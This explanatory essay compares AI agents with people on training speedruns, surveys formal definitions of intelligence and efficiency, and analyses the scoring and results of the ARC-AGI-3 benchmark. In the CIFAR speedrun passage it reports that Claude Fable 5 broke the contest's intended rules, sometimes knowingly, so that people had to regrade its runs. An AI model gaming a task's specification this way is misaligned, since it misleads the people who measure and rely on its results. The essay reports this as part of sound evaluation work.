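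Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had already tuned his own training program by hand. Over two days, an agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these made the program about 11% better at reaching GPT-2's level. In another case, an agent made a calculation on graphs 142 times faster, mainly by replacing plain Python with calls to a fast library.

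The budgets also differ. Four to eight hours of human work costs $600–1,200 at METR's wage, and METR's definition would lead us to expect a good agent to be ahead in that range. Anthropic doesn't report how far a person would get in a month, or what Claude's runs cost, so nobody can calculate an expenditure horizon from its test. Differences between the models may also explain some of the gap, since METR did not test Mythos Preview on the speedrun.

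Anthropic calls its result superhuman, which is fair for a few hours' work on a program with plenty of room for improvement. The rise from 3 to 52 times on an unchanged task is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of work. But neither figure shows that an agent can beat experts who have months to work, and the agents in METR's test did not beat them.

### Results from newer models

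The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The best evidence on these models comes from a variant of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and related settings, but not the design of the network.

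Agents had already beaten a human result in this variant, but by spending a lot. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that develops open-source AI tools, describes two weeks of work by agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 in the best human entry at the time. The two agents made about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost $35,000 at $2.50 an hour. At METR's rate for the main speedrun, a 2% improvement would take about $5,000 of human work. The comparison is rough because the two contests differ, but it doesn't suggest that the agents were cheaper than people.

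Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later compared many models on the same kind of task. The last column shows how much of the gap between the starting program and the human record each agent closed.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Length of run | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
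| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |

From these figures, the starting point works out to about 3,290 steps and the human record to about 2,600. Fable 5 ran for much longer than the other Claude models, but it was already ahead of them after the first day. About half of its improvement came later, at roughly an eighth of the first day's pace, so its progress slowed without reaching a clear limit.

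No agent in the table matched the human record, even though all of them started from a program with known room for improvement. They may also have drawn on memory of some later records, as Opus 4.7 did in METR's discarded runs. Prime Intellect's ranking doesn't include what people spent, so it can't be used to calculate an expenditure horizon for Fable 5. But the ranking does suggest that METR's figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 understate what the newest agents can do.

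A better harness may matter less than a better model. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three models on the step-counting task, each with two harnesses. The harness had little effect on the final records compared with the noise in the experiment, but it changed how the agents worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran side experiments, such as testing an optimiser on made-up data first, and it ran about six times as many per training run with the Prime Agent harness as with Claude Code.

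Fable 5 also improved a record that two of the models METR tested, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Each model could use 100 million tokens. Fable reduced the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.828 seconds by shrinking the images. It also broke the intended rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to do a lot of regrading to isolate the real speedup.

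## Is efficiency part of what intelligence is?

Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 training runs to beat a human result by 2%. Some researchers define intelligence as the ability to reach goals, and by that definition the number of runs doesn't affect how intelligent the agents are. Others define it as the ability to reach goals with few resources, which makes the agents less intelligent for having needed so many runs. Researchers who prefer the second definition disagree about whether the resource that matters is computation, energy or experience.

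### Success at any cost

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared many definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here can be a person, an animal or a machine. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game that awards points. Their formula is

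Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum covers every such environment that a computer could simulate.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The choice of weights can change the ranking of agents, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that even measuring K with a different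 programming language can do so.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to rewards would do better, since it could find some pattern in a great many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe building a practical test from Υ as "not straightforward".

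The formula has no term for computation. The agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs on each turn. An agent that uses a supercomputer for a century before each move therefore gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computation out of their definition of intelligence, calling resource limits in such a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already faces them, so the definition need not mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent for using too much computation. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person, and argue that we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its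 brain is smaller. They consider maximizing intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research, but treat that ratio as a separate quantity from intelligence.

Their measure does include efficiency in using experience. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0.01 for each correct guess over 100 turns. An agent that works out the rule after 10 turns gets a total of about 0.9, and one that needs 60 turns gets about 0.4.

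### Dividing by resources

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, included resource use in his definition of intelligence in his 2008 essay *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. He measures optimisation by the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as the one it achieved. A smaller fraction means more optimisation, and one in 1,024 (2¹⁰) corresponds to 10 bits. "Cross-domain" excludes bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, because neither can do the other's task. "Efficient" relates the result to the resources the agent used. A summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes the measure as inversely proportional to resources. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) uses the same phrase to explain general intelligence.

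Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed two measures. "Pragmatic general intelligence" resembles Legg and Hutter's, but lets the tester choose the weights of different goals and environments. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" also divides by the resources used. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives the second formula as

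Π = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(T) · η(Q) · V ÷ Q

Here ν is the weight of environment μ, and γ is the weight of goal g in that environment. τ is 1 if the time period T suits the goal and 0 if it doesn't. V is how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal. Q is the amount of resources, with time, memory and energy combined into one number, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount.

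Dividing by Q can put a nearly useless agent ahead of a capable one. An agent with a V of 0.9 that uses 100 units scores 0.009 on a task, while an agent with a V of 0.01 that uses half a unit scores 0.02. The one-watt chip that guesses at random does well on accuracy per watt for the same reason.

The formula also gives higher scores for erratic resource use. Suppose two agents have the same V and use 50 units on average, but one always uses 50 and the other uses 1 unit half the time and 99 units the other half. The average of 1/Q is 0.02 for the steady agent and 0.505 for the erratic one, so the erratic agent scores about 25 times as high.

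Goertzel suggests avoiding both problems by treating savings of time, memory and energy as separate objectives alongside the agent's other goals. A tester could then identify the Pareto frontier, but would no longer have a single number for intelligence.

He measures breadth separately, by how evenly an agent's efficiency is spread over different situations. An agent that does equally well in eight situations has three bits of breadth, and one that succeeds in only one has zero. If either agent got the same results with a tenth of the resources in every situation, its efficiency would rise tenfold but its breadth would stay the same, so a gain in efficiency does not by itself make an agent more general.

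### Learning from little

The resource in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is information. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. His formula for reaching a set level of skill is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ P_C · GD ÷ (P + E)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
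| ω | The value the tester places on the task |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving it |
| P_C | The probability of a particular course of training, C, that brings the system to that level |
| GD (generalisation difficulty) | The share of the solution that is still missing given the initial system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training |
| P (priors) | The share of the solution that the initial system already contains |
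| E (experience) | The relevant new information the system receives during training, divided by the length of the solution |

The "solution" is the shortest program that reaches skill θ, and the sum covers every course of training that succeeds. GD, P and E all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so they can only be estimated.

Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long, the system starts with 200 of them, and it receives 300 bits of relevant information in training. Then P is 0.2 and E is 0.3. The simplest program that performs perfectly in training contains only 200 of those 300 bits, because the other 100 make no difference until the test. Adding the 200 bits the system started with leaves 600 missing, so GD is 0.6. If ω and θ are both 1 and training always succeeds, the score is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2.

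A slower learner that has to see all the material twice has an E of 0.6 and scores 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. If the faster learner reached the required skill only half the time, its score would fall to 0.6, below the slower learner's.

A system that starts with the complete solution has a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0, so it scores 0 however well it performs. Chollet regards skill as a product of intelligence rather than intelligence itself, so a chess program that cannot learn has skill, but the intelligence belongs to whatever produced the program.

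The denominator does not include computation, so a system could run on a supercomputer for a year after each training example and keep the same score. Chollet says researchers could add efficiency with computation, time, energy and risk to the formula, but he considers efficiency with information the most useful for AI research at present. He also requires a fair comparison to set a level of skill that all the systems can reach, which makes his definition a fixed-target measure with information as the resource. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark of unfamiliar games, applies a version of the idea by counting moves.

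One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just the efficient acquisition of skills, but accepts that this is one sign of it. An elderly doctor who no longer learns new methods but still solves difficult cases is a problem for Chollet's definition, because most people would call the doctor intelligent now, not just say that the doctor's skill came from past intelligence. Chollet claims only that his definition helps researchers build and test more general systems, not that it is the one true definition.

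### A limit instead of a ratio

A definition of intelligence can also include limited resources as a condition the agent has to work under. Pei Wang, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources", as quoted in Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Wang means that the system has finite processing power, must respond in real time and must accept tasks nobody prepared it for. Merge sort would not count as intelligent on this view, however fast it is, because it has all the knowledge and time it needs.

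Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave the idea a mathematical form in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action, which may require more computation than any machine can do in time. They ask instead for the best program that a given machine M can run:

best program = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that fit on M

V is the expected success in environments E when machine M runs program l, and argmax picks the program with the highest V. Because the program runs on a real machine, an answer that comes too late lowers V.

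Russell and Subramanian's definition can rank programs differently from a measure that divides success by resources used. Suppose a machine has one second to choose a move. Program A thinks for 0.9 seconds and finds the best move 80% of the time, while program B thinks for 0.1 seconds and finds it 70% of the time. A is better under the definition because unused time earns no credit. Dividing the success rate by seconds used favours B, which scores 7 to A's 0.89.

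Finding the best program is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently complex problems as any program could on the original machine. A tenfold saving in computation doesn't affect whether a program meets this standard, because a fixed factor ten times larger would make up for the difference.

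The best argument for including some limit on computation is that we can't measure most progress in AI with a definition that ignores it. Most of what AI researchers do is find ways to act well without unlimited computation. AIXI is at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale and takes only a few lines of mathematics to define. If computation were unlimited, those few lines would largely solve the problem of designing an intelligent agent.

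### The machine that stores every conversation

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that many people take as proof that intelligence requires efficiency. Block was criticising the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person can't tell which is which. His machine contains a table with a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. When the judge types a message, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass the test, but Block thought it plainly unintelligent, because any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them.

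The table would have to be enormous. According to Legg and Hutter, people can predict English text well enough to compress it to about one bit per character. At that rate, there are roughly 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, plausible messages of 100 characters, and each additional message multiplies the number of possible conversations by another 10³⁰.

| Messages from the judge | Entries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10³⁰ |
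| 2 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 3 | 10⁹⁰ |
| 10 | 10³⁰¹ |

At 100 bytes per reply, even the table for one message would need billions of times the storage of all the world's computers. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to store the table for three messages. A five-minute conversation could include about ten messages.

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, uses such figures to defend the Turing test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). If a machine small enough to exist in our universe can hold a long, sensible conversation on any subject, it can't be using a table of conversations. It must have a more general way of producing replies, which Shieber takes as strong evidence of intelligence. Block had anticipated the objection about size and replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was arguing about what intelligence *means*. His reply is sound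 as a point about meaning, but it doesn't undermine Shieber's argument about evidence.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a more general version in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A lookup table of replies grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a thinker needs only a little more memory for each message. This difference in growth may be what separates the table from a mind. Aaronson finds the idea appealing but is reluctant to endorse it as a test of whether a machine has a mind.

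These arguments set an upper limit on size, but they do not show that a smaller system is more intelligent. Suppose two programs converse equally well, and one takes up 10 gigabytes and the other 1,000. Both are far too small to contain Block's table, so his example gives no reason to rank either above the other. The hundredfold difference in size also has no effect on whether their memory grows exponentially.

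The example helps even less if efficiency is measured by computation. After ten messages, the conversation carries about 1,000 bits of information, so looking up the reply in a well-organised table could take about 1,000 steps (ignoring the time signals would need to cross such a large memory). A language model with a billion parameters needs about two billion operations for a single token. Block's machine would therefore use far less computation per answer than any program that worked out the reply. Its waste is in its memory and in the work of filling the table, and a tester who counts only inference would miss both.

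Legg and Hutter mention David Dowe's proposal that the Turing test also require the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject. But limiting only the length of the program would exclude the table while still allowing short programs that take far too long to run. A chess program that checks every possible continuation before each move could fit on a few pages and would play perfectly if it could finish. It never would, because there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess by Claude Shannon's estimate. Excluding both programs requires limits on both memory and time.

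The definitions also disagree about whether the table is unintelligent, and why. It scores zero on Chollet's formula, whatever its size, because it starts with every answer and has nothing to learn. Legg and Hutter would call a large enough table intelligent, since they don't care whether an agent is "absurdly inefficient" if it succeeds in a wide range of environments. But a table that covered only conversation could fail on their measure. So the common feeling that Block's machine is unintelligent may come from its inability to learn rather than its size.

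### Physical definitions

Some recent definitions count energy or heat instead of program size. In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) measures learning efficiency as the gain in useful information divided by the energy lost as heat. Information is useful if it helps the system predict or control something that affects its goals. He counts only useful information because much of what a system stores may be useless to it, so storing a lot does not make it intelligent.

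In his toy example, an agent sees two random bits, and only the first determines the right action. One agent learns to copy the first bit, while another memorises the right action for all four combinations. Both have one bit of useful information and act perfectly during training. Djordjevic assumes that each training round requires two bit erasures for the first agent and three for the second, at the Landauer limit. Over eight rounds, the first agent therefore gets 1/16 of a useful bit per erasure and the second gets 1/24.

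The first agent's 50% advantage in efficiency follows from the assumed number of erasures. The agents differ more in how well they cope with new environments that have up to four irrelevant bits. Djordjevic calls the average success rate across environments "adaptive reach", and it was 1.00 for the agent with the rule and 0.54 for the one with the table. He measures reach and efficiency separately, partly because a trained system that has stopped learning has a learning efficiency of zero but may still be highly capable.

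Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, combines success and resource use in one ratio, the physical work an agent does towards its goal divided by the information it irreversibly processes, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). The work includes the effects that the agent sets off in its surroundings, minus what would have happened anyway.

A measure in units of work depends on what the agent is connected to. If a simple controller processes 1,000 nats to open a dam, and the water released does 10¹² joules of work towards the controller's goal, it achieves 10⁹ joules per nat. The same controller connected to a garden tap would achieve almost nothing. A mathematician who proves a theorem also does very little physical work. Fagan lets the tester count only the work relevant to a chosen goal, but that wouldn't remove the difference between the dam and the tap. His ratio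 may suit the comparison of two controllers for the same dam, but as a definition of intelligence it rates agents with powerful equipment too highly.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* avoids this problem by scoring intelligence on task performance and comparing that score with power. A ratio of this kind would count energy twice if its definition of intelligence already included energy.

### A Turing test with an energy meter

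*Can machines think efficiently?* (Winchell, 2025) adds energy use to the Turing test. A judge questions two hidden players, a truth-teller and a liar who pretends to be the truth-teller. The judge sees each answer and how much energy the player used to produce it, measured by an imaginary device called a psychoergometer. Winchell then asks what happens when a machine plays the liar.

His example question is 34,957 + 70,764. A person needs about 30 seconds to answer, which takes about 600 joules at the brain's 20 W. A pocket calculator answers almost at once and uses well under a joule. With energy readings, the judge could tell the two apart even if both gave the same answer after the same delay.

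But a machine does well in the game by using the same amount of energy as a person, not less. A machine that uses a hundredth of the energy is as easy to identify as one that uses a hundred times as much. The more efficient machine could pass by wasting energy, much as a machine in the ordinary Turing test might answer arithmetic questions slowly on purpose. For short written questions, energy use may not distinguish people from machines, since a brain and a chatbot use similar amounts.

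Winchell acknowledges that the psychoergometer does not exist and is impossible in practice, and he suggests a simpler device that measures only part of the energy. A tester would also have to decide which energy to count. Winchell would include the energy needed to store knowledge until somebody asks for it. This makes it hard to compare people with machines, because a brain uses the same 20 W to store knowledge and to keep the person alive.

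He also favors a limit on resources because it guarantees that the test ends. With a finite set of questions and a finite budget for each player, a tester can run every player until it answers or exhausts the budget, then rank the results. If the players are computer programs with unlimited computation and the set of questions is infinite, no general procedure can decide which one is better on every question. This is a good reason to set a budget when comparing systems, but the budget doesn't have to be part of what intelligence means. Turing's prediction about his test assumed only five minutes of questioning.

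Winchell himself expects people to create artificial general intelligence first and "eventually" make it as energy-efficient as humans on most tasks. This assumes that a system can be generally intelligent before it is efficient.

### Power and efficiency

Suppose system A solves 90 of 100 research problems at $1,000 per attempt, and system B solves 20 at $1 per attempt. A spends $1,111 per solved problem, and B spends $5. If more attempts don't help B with the other 80 problems, its low price doesn't help a customer who needs those solved. It would be strange to call B the more intelligent system because it is over 200 times cheaper per solution. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about a test proposed by W. D. Smith, which allows only problems that a computer can still solve in a reasonable time as they get larger. They argue that if a breakthrough let agents solve some harder problems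 too, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

Hardware changes give another reason to separate capability from efficiency. If a company moves a model to chips that use half the energy, and the model gives the same answers at the same speed, its accuracy per joule doubles. If intelligence were success divided by energy, the model's intelligence would have doubled too, even though it can do nothing new.

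One argument for counting efficiency as part of intelligence is that people often judge one another by the resources they use. Someone who solves a puzzle in a minute seems cleverer than someone who needs a week, and many intelligence tests have time limits. Learning from one example also seems more intelligent than learning from a thousand. Legg and Hutter's rat example shows only that we don't care about brain size. Adult brains use fairly similar amounts of energy, so judging people has given us little practice in deciding whether energy should count.

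Efficiency can also make a system more powerful. If system C finds answers with a tenth of the computation that system D needs, C can examine ten times as many possibilities on the same machine before a deadline, and it may solve problems that D can't. Legg and Hutter overlook this when they claim that resource limits are superfluous, because the environments in their formula pause while the agent computes. If the environments kept running, a slow agent would lose rewards and its score would fall. The score would then reflect efficiency to the extent that it led to more success, without being divided by the resources used.

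That seems the best way to include computation in a definition of intelligence. It ranks the rat equal to the person, ranks the problem-solver that uses more computation above the one that uses less, and excludes programs that would need longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. The case for including efficiency with experience is stronger, because learning and adaptation are central to most definitions, and an agent that needs less experience can succeed where little is available.

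Whether a single definition of intelligence should cover both capability and learning efficiency is partly a matter of choice. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a definition of a vague everyday idea can't be strictly right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. He judged definitions by their similarity to ordinary use, exactness, usefulness to science and simplicity. Chen hopes to find one definition that works for both people and machines, and proposes the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. But Carnap's treatment of probability may suit this dispute better. He found that people who argued about "probability" were often discussing two different things, the strength of evidence for a claim and how often an event happens in the long run. Similarly, how much a system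 can do and how little it needs in order to learn are both worth measuring, and a system can improve in one without improving in the other.

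## What happened when a benchmark scored efficiency against people?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that tests how efficiently an AI system learns something new. The system gets no instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. The games were made by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, and they apply Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

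### Games without instructions

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), each game shows the player a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo the last move and, in some games, click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones combine rules the player has already discovered. The player also has to work out the goal.

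The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowledge of the world helps little. A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide, and that some pursue goals. The designers also ran a million random moves to check that luck would not solve any level after the first.

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its own competition. The private games are harder and follow different rules. ARC Prize's official scores are for the 55 semi-private games.

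### Who sets the human baseline?

ARC Prize paid members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt per person. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

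To set the baseline for each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and takes the middle count, or the higher of the middle two counts if the number of people is even. People who got stuck are left out, so on a hard level the baseline describes the better players. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

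Until April 2026, ARC Prize used a stricter baseline, the second-best player, and capped the score for each level at 100%. It found that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice put the lowest number of actions out of reach, however well the person played afterwards. It also found that somebody could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still finish below 100%. It therefore switched to the median player and raised the limit for a level to 115%. It estimated that the two changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

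### Scoring a game

Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the number of actions the AI system took. The level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio of baseline actions to the system's actions because half credit for taking twice as many seemed too generous.

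The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper limits h/a to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level to score up to 1.3225, but the paper's text gives the limit as 115%. ARC Prize's current scoring page confirms the lower limit, stating that a level "can receive at most 1.15". A system reaches that limit by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, because √1.15 is about 1.07, and saving more actions doesn't raise the level's score.

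A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. The total score is the plain average over all games. The table shows the calculation for an invented game with five levels.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI actions | (h/a)² | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
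| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 60 | 120 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The last column adds up to 10.41. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 69.4%. The equation in the paper would have given 74.0%.

The score for the whole game also can't exceed the weight of the completed levels divided by the total weight. If a system completed only the first four levels and scored 1.15 on each, its average would be 11.5 ÷ 15, or 76.7%, but the limit would reduce its score to 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%.

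A system that completes all five levels can score at most 100%, and it can reach that without matching people on every level. If it scored 1.15 on each of the first four levels, it would need only 0.70 on the fifth, which it could get with about 20% more actions than the baseline. ARC Prize's statement that 100% means matching or beating the baseline on every level was true under the old rules but isn't quite true under the new ones.

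To save money, ARC Prize stops a system that has used five times the baseline on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4%. But a player has to finish one level to reach the next. Suppose a system needs six times the baseline on level 2 and would match people on the other four levels. It would score 87% without the cut-off, but only 7% if the cut-off ends the game. The rule could therefore greatly lower the score of a system that is slow to grasp a game and then plays it well.

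### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The first scores were so low that small changes in testing could reorder the models. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first at launch, with 0.37%. In the April version of the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. The easier baseline can't fully explain the changes, because GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%.

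Scores on ARC-AGI-3 changed little in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5. Then GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI offers its customers. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarises the history when the history gets too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. The table shows the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

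| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

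The small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may not mean much. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so a bad result on a single game could explain why maximum effort scored 1.3 points lower than high effort.

Others have since claimed similar scores with an older model. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness and cites 100% for the same model with a harness from NVIDIA. These claims are weaker evidence than the Astra results if they come from the public games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, outside developers report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores on public games, and ARC Prize rarely checks them. The public games are easier, and anyone can study them in advance. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

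### Why did more reasoning cost less?

With the Provider Adapter, the model's cost fell at every step from no reasoning to maximum effort, by 26% in all. With the Standard harness, maximum effort gave both the highest score and the lowest cost.

The likely explanation is that each action requires a new request to the model, which has to process the latest grid and the history again, so a game costs roughly the number of actions times the cost per action. Reasoning raises the cost per action but can prevent wasted moves. For example, 200 actions at 10 cents each cost $20, while 80 better-chosen actions at 20 cents each cost $16. ARC Prize's table gives only scores and costs, so this explanation is an inference.

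The pattern is less regular with the Standard harness. Low effort cost less than medium effort but scored only 17.5%, about half the score with no reasoning. A system that gets stuck early adds no cost for the later levels, so a low cost can also be a sign of failure. Comparing costs is safer where the results match, as they nearly do with the Provider Adapter.

### What people cost

ARC Prize paid testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Some testers got up to $140 per session. Testers attempted about nine games per session, so the $115 works out to $12.78 per attempted game. To compare this with Astra, the table divides the cost of a run by 55, assuming each run went through the semi-private games once.

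| | Cost per game | Multiple of $12.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, Standard harness, max effort | $475 | 37 |
| Astra, Provider Adapter, high effort | $342 | 27 |
| Person, per attempt | $12.78 | 1 |
| Person, per completed public game | about $40 | about 3 |

The $40 figure uses the cost-per-success formula. A game that half the testers complete takes two attempts on average, or about $26, and one that a seventh of them complete takes seven, or about $89. Averaging over the 25 public games and adding the bonus gives $40. By that measure, Astra's best run cost eight or nine times as much as human testers, rather than 27 times. The gap may be smaller on the semi-private games, which are harder, so fewer human attempts would succeed.

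The gap might not last long. Studies of other benchmarks found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 13-fold a year. At those rates, the $342 would fall to between $26 and $68 within a year.

ARC Prize also gives a much lower cost for people, based on the energy their brains use. A brain using 20 watts for 90 minutes consumes 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.6 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 0.067 cents per game. ARC Prize considers this a better comparison with the cost of AI than the testers' pay, which mostly compensates them for their time and willingness to take part.

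Astra's full commercial price of $342 is about 500,000 times the brain's energy cost of 0.067 cents, but that price covers more than electricity. If electricity made up just 1% of it, the ratio of energy costs would be about 5,000. Astra would still use far more energy than a brain on these games, but calculating the actual ratio requires measuring its electricity use.

### Is an action the right thing to count?

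Astra was more expensive than people but needed fewer actions. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

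That finding makes action counts less informative than ARC Prize had hoped. If models either fail to understand a game or play it efficiently, their scores differ mostly because of how many levels they complete, and completion rate alone would probably rank them in much the same order. Action counts still help distinguish a system that completes levels by trying everything.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives further reasons for measuring efficiency in actions rather than other resources. Fewer actions mean less experience with the game and less exposure to danger in it. An action is also the same for a person and a machine, whereas nobody can count the operations in a brain. Counting actions suits work in which trying something costs much more than thinking about it. A chemist whose experiments cost $10,000 each would pay for a few hours of computing to avoid one.

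The score does not count anything a model does between actions. A model that has worked out the rules can test thousands of routes in its reasoning or in code, then make only the moves on the best one. In a separate trial with a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model run its own programs, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game and then extended it to handle fights and moving guards. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code or take notes.

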